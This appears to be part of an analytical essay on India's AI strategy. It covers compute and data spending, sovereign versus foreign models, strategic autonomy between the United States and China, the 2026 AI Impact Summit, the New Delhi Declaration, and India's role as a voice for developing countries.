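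Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the mission still spends too much on computing and too little on data. Compute subsidies take over 40 percent of its budget, and he points out that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help. Data in Indian languages gets scarcer, because machine-written text is filling the web and the last speakers of some languages are dying. He would put additional money into recording those speakers and digitizing old court records and radio tapes. By his account, the mission spent only about 8 billion of the 20 billion rupees in its budget last year, so money isn't the only obstacle.

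His argument about prices is strongest for a country willing to reach each level of AI ability a few years late. The leading companies keep spending more to stay ahead, so India would never catch up by waiting for cheaper chips. But the official's complaint about idle GPUs supports Sahdev's conclusion, because buying more chips makes little sense when the existing ones lack users.

### Adopting foreign models or building Indian ones

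The case for adopting existing AI models is that others have already paid to develop them. An Indian hospital can use a better model than any Indian company could train, and the government can spend its money on data, teachers and useful services. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say that using AI more widely and dealing with its effects are more immediate concerns for India than frontier AI.

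The most serious objection is that a foreign supplier can cut off access. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreigners from using new Anthropic models, and Lan cites the American branch of an Indian think tank on the alarm this caused in India. Open models such as GPT-OSS-120B partly answer this objection, because nobody can take back a copy that an Indian company has already downloaded, but developers may stop publishing new ones.

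Supporters of sovereign AI want to protect sensitive data, keep more of the profits at home and have models that suit Indian languages and culture. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, finds similar motives in many countries. Building models in India also helps develop and keep talent, because researchers learn to train large models by training them, and the best will keep leaving if no one in India does so.

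Indian models still run on foreign chips. India's subsidised chip plants won't change this soon, because the scheme was designed for simpler products such as memory and car chips. The United Arab Emirates is paying for a machine with American chips that will be one of India's most powerful AI computers, though Indian law will govern its data. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and that they should aim to manage their dependence.

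Depending on foreign online models is more dangerous than depending on foreign chips, however. A foreign company can switch off an online model overnight, while chips already in an Indian data centre will keep working for years after an export ban. That is a good reason to keep some Indian models running for essential services, even if they are worse than the best foreign ones, but a much weaker reason to spend billions trying to match the best. For now, it makes sense for India to rent or download foreign models for the hardest work and build small ones of its own where language, privacy or reliability matters most.

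## India between the United States and China, and as a voice for developing countries

A country that runs foreign AI models on foreign chips has to stay on good terms with the governments that can cut off the supply. Agrawal has written much more about how India handles such governments than about AI. His fullest account is his 2024 Foreign Policy essay, *The New Idea of India*.

### Agrawal's new idea of India

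Agrawal argued that India was becoming a different country from the one its founders intended. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, wanted a secular and liberal republic, unlike Pakistan, which began as a homeland for Muslims. Narendra Modi defines the nation through Hinduism and prefers a powerful leader to a liberal one. Agrawal saw an "illiberal, Hindi-dominated, and Hindu-first nation" emerging, and thought foreign governments would handle its growing influence better if they recognised this soon. In The Ringer's *What Kind of a Superpower Is India Becoming?* (2024), he said that Indians will "chart their own path", although Westerners tend to assume that every country wants to become more like them.

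He also argued that Indians wanted this change. In Foreign Policy's *Why Modi Is So Popular*, an interview about the essay, he called this the "somewhat controversial" part, because it's easy to see Modi as a strongman who forces his ideas on the country. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) sets out its religious programme in its manifestos, and its share of the national vote rose from 31 percent in 2014 to 37 percent in 2019. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Hindus said that being Hindu was very important to being truly Indian. Modi had also delivered roads, toilets and piped water. Agrawal expected that if Modi left, someone similar would replace him.

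Votes are weak evidence of what people want if the government influences what they hear. Agrawal wrote that India had fallen to 161st of 180 countries for press freedom, and he said in the interview that the main opposition party couldn't use its bank accounts because of a tax dispute. He quoted the novelist Arundhati Roy, who thinks the BJP has relentlessly spread Hindu supremacy. If she is right, the party created much of the demand it now satisfies. Even in 2019, 63 percent of voters did not vote for the BJP. Two months after the essay appeared, the party lost its majority in parliament and needed allies to stay in power, although its share of the vote barely changed.

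Foreign governments can take Agrawal's advice without deciding whether Modi followed public opinion or shaped it, because they deal with the same India either way.

Agrawal's main example of India's new foreign policy was oil. India bought less than 1 percent of Russia's crude exports before the invasion of Ukraine and more than half by 2024, at a discount, while Western countries tried to isolate Moscow. He also wrote that when Canada's prime minister said there were credible allegations that Indian agents had arranged the murder of a Sikh separatist in British Columbia, India denied it and the accusation rallied Modi's supporters. Agrawal thought India had become more assertive because it knew other countries needed it. For Washington, he wrote, keeping India from moving closer to Beijing was a win that "papers over other disagreements."

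### The tariffs of 2025

Later events undercut that last judgment. In the summer of 2025, Donald Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on Indian goods after Modi refused to agree that Trump had ended that May's fighting between India and Pakistan. Trump also told India to stop buying Russian oil. A year earlier, Agrawal had said that the oil trade "kind of works for everyone", because if India stopped buying, world prices would rise and Americans would pay more. He may have been right about prices, but that did not protect India from Trump's tariffs.

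In *The Partner System Repriced*, a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Raman (2026) blames Trump's fixed beliefs and deal-by-deal style, along with American frustration over trade, immigration and defence that had been building for years. On this account, the disagreements Agrawal thought Washington would overlook had long been getting worse.

Agrawal discussed the dispute in public at least twice that year. He and Raghuram Rajan were guests on an episode of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast about whether India could keep its independence and rise as a great power without choosing a side. In *How did India-US relations decline so suddenly?*, an episode of Al Jazeera's The Bottom Line, the host asked him and Anja Manuel of the Aspen Security Forum whether the quarrel was a blip or the start of a major realignment. The published summaries include these questions but not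 the guests' answers, so they don't show whether Agrawal or Rajan thinks India must choose a side.

Agrawal interviewed Shivshankar Menon on FP Live (2025) in June, before the tariffs. The programme's summary again gives only the topic, so the following claims come from elsewhere and are Menon's rather than Agrawal's. In an interview the same week, published as The Week's *'India must avoid seeing the world through the lens of Trump'* (2025), Menon also said that feeling threatened by Bangladesh, Nepal or Sri Lanka showed a lack of confidence. Menon (2026) went further in *India's Role in a Disordered World*, an essay that Foreign Policy co-published, writing that there was no longer a world order "or even a pretense of one."

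Relations had improved by early 2026. A Carnegie Endowment podcast's reading list from that February includes articles on new Indian trade deals with the United States and the European Union.

### Strategic autonomy when two countries lead in AI

Strategic autonomy is India's policy of working with rival powers without joining an alliance led by any of them. Agrawal defines it more bluntly as self-interest, saying that India looks at a situation and picks "the thing that works to its advantage." India usually does this through what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls multi-alignment. It builds closer ties with the United States and the West while keeping its relations with other countries and institutions, so that it never depends on one partner.

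Oil suits this policy well because many countries sell it and one barrel is much like another, so India can change suppliers when the price or the politics changes. Advanced AI is much harder to buy this way. In Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a Carnegie India podcast, Nidhi Singh remarked that a small number of countries control access to the most capable models. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, replied that only two countries do.

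India has largely ruled out China as a source of AI. Pramit Chaudhuri of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out in GZERO Media's *India's AI power play* that India has a very hostile relationship with China and bars most Chinese platforms. That leaves American companies to supply most online frontier models. An Indian bank can spread its business among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in case one of them raises prices or goes offline, but US export rules can cover all three. Downloadable Chinese models are a partial alternative, since an Indian company can run them on its own machines without sending data to China.

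Ravindran thinks India's best bargaining tool is access to its huge market. Agrawal said much the same about diplomacy in general in 2024, when he called India's purchasing power a "calling card". Offering market access should work fairly well on companies, which want Indian customers. But Ravindran expects governments to control access to the most dangerous models, so India would have to negotiate with Washington, which may care more about security than sales. The tariffs are a discouraging precedent, because the size of India's market didn't prevent them.

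American officials have started using India's term, strategic autonomy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments in New Delhi in February 2026 that it was "a necessity for independent nations", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). He proposed that they achieve it with American chips, cloud services and models, while keeping sensitive data at home. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts this with India's aim of building AI capability from the ground up and France's aim of independence from a few powerful technology companies. A country that accepts the American offer controls its data but still needs the US government's permission for the next generation of chips.

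Some Indian commentators now care more about India's influence than its independence. Nirupama Rao, the former foreign secretary whom Agrawal interviewed in 2025, argues for "strategic agency", meaning that India should be able to shape standards and make choices that others have to take seriously. She made this argument, which is hers alone, for the outlet India Narrative, according to IANS's *India's AI Strategy* (2026). Rao accepts that India will depend on others but wants it to have several partners and stronger research of its own.

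The Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (December 5, 2026) recommends that India become a dependable supplier and work with trusted countries that lead in frontier technology. Its examples of India's partnerships include the Quad, which links India with the United States, Japan and Australia, and Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Neither is a military alliance, so India can join both and still call itself autonomous. But China belongs to neither, and in AI India already leans heavily toward the United States.

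### The AI Impact Summit

India presented itself as an alternative to the United States and China when it hosted the AI Impact Summit from February 16 to 21, 2026. According to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), it appealed to countries that have neither America's AI companies nor China's know-how and rare earths, and cast itself as a "moral voice" for them.

Delegates from more than 100 countries attended the summit in India, including over 20 heads of state, as did the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The first summit in the series had been a closed meeting about AI's risks, but India let in 300,000 people, many of them young engineers. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said this was part of a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers. China sent a smaller delegation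 than it had to the previous summit in Paris, possibly because of the Chinese New Year.

The government announced more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for technology startups. The infrastructure figure is nearly 200 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, but companies can delay or cancel their pledges. Google's Sundar Pichai presented a $15 billion AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Data centres on this scale need a lot of water and electricity, and a Carnegie Endowment essay collection (2026) urges India to set environmental conditions before companies build them. An Indian university also caused embarrassment that week by presenting a Chinese company's robot dog as its own.

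Agrawal has no known article, interview or panel about the AI summit, but his description of India's turn chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2023 fits it well. He wrote that Modi turned a rotating job that most countries consider perfunctory into a "marketing machine", with giant billboards and live television. The summit came with a Guinness World Record for the 250,946 people who pledged in one day to use AI responsibly.

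### The New Delhi Declaration

The summit's main diplomatic result was the New Delhi Declaration, a text about sharing the benefits of AI. As of February 21, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 endorsers by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

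The figure of 89 in some reports counts only countries. The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, both of which appear in the list of endorsers in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. (The headline's 81 is wrong, and the article itself gives 88.)

Both the United States and China signed the declaration. The American signature was more surprising, because the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, and Kratsios told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration binds no one, which made it easier to sign. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

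Ravindran, who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, acknowledged a similar compromise. His group produced a guidance note listing the issues a national AI policy should address, and 22 countries endorsed it. He said almost none of them would have done so if the group had told them what to do.

AI companies also made only light promises in New Delhi. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use AI, and to test it better in more languages and settings. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to define intolerable risks and not to release models that exceeded them, but several never published the safety plans they had promised. The New Delhi summit therefore replaced a strong commitment that companies often ignored with a weaker one that they may find easier to keep, though two companies declined to sign it.

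### Whether the summit neglected safety

Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The declaration doesn't mention frontier AI or its risks, although OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* traces a longer decline, in which the hosts' focus moved from safety to "action" and then to "impact", while technology executives kept attending but ignored other international forums. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also criticised the summit later, which caused a political uproar in India, according to Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?*.

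Ravindran rejects the charge, estimating that more than 60 percent of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That figure doesn't show how many dealt with safety, because a session on giving farmers cheaper chatbots would count as access. His better argument is that it would have been wrong to open with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. The number is rhetorical, and many AI researchers put the risk far higher. But he has a point about what poorer countries need from safety work. A medical chatbot could pass every test in English and still give dangerous advice in Marathi, and few people have built tests that would catch this.

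His group's other product, the Trusted AI Commons, is meant to help with this as a shared collection of tests and advice for using AI where money and data are scarce. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea, but the group didn't get enough money to develop new tests, so for now the Commons will only include existing ones.

Within months of the summit, AI models could find and exploit software flaws on their own, which made it harder to treat frontier risks as a rich country's concern. Ravindran admitted that people hadn't expected this ability, that India would have to rely on somebody else's frontier model to find flaws in its own software, and that Indian developers hadn't focused on the problem. He still expects the world to adjust, with developers routinely using AI to check their code. But a country whose people receive welfare and buy vegetables through shared digital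 systems has at least as much to lose from such attacks as a rich one, so a summit about development had good reason to discuss them.

### Speaking for the Global South

India can reasonably claim to understand what other developing countries need from AI. It has many languages that AI companies serve badly, hundreds of millions of poor people, and practical experience it has already shared with Ethiopia. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) credits the hosts with widening a narrow agenda to include development and digital divides, but notes that experts doubted whether the summit could change how the world governs AI.

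India has no mandate to speak for other countries, even if it understands their needs. China is courting many of the same governments by calling AI a "public good", and Brazil, which co-chaired the working group on safety, has a strong voice of its own. In Agrawal's essay, a shared belief that the West applies double standards connects India with the Global South. Governments can share that complaint without having a common position on chips or data.

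Harsh V. Pant of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, argues that India can't credibly champion trustworthy AI abroad unless its own rules are coherent, including those on personal data and biased algorithms. India's AI guidelines, which Ravindran helped draft, rely partly on self-regulation and voluntary commitments. *The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urges India to set an example for emerging economies through legislation.

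India's interests also differ from those of smaller countries. Asked what fairer access to the most powerful models would look like, Ravindran said that a country of India's size should try to join the two leaders if it could, rather than only negotiate fair access with them. That is sensible advice for India, but it doesn't help smaller signatories of the declaration such as Rwanda and Nepal. It is also what one would expect from Agrawal's account of strategic autonomy, which describes a government that puts self-interest ahead of ideology and morality.

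Such a government can still be useful to others where their interests overlap. Tests for neglected languages, for example, benefit India directly, and other countries can reuse the methods. India has less reason to share scarce chips or to give up a private deal with Washington for the sake of a common position. Funding the Trusted AI Commons would therefore be a cheap way for India to support its claim to speak for developing countries. India will host the Commons, which needs money, and Ravindran wants governments to commit more resources at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.
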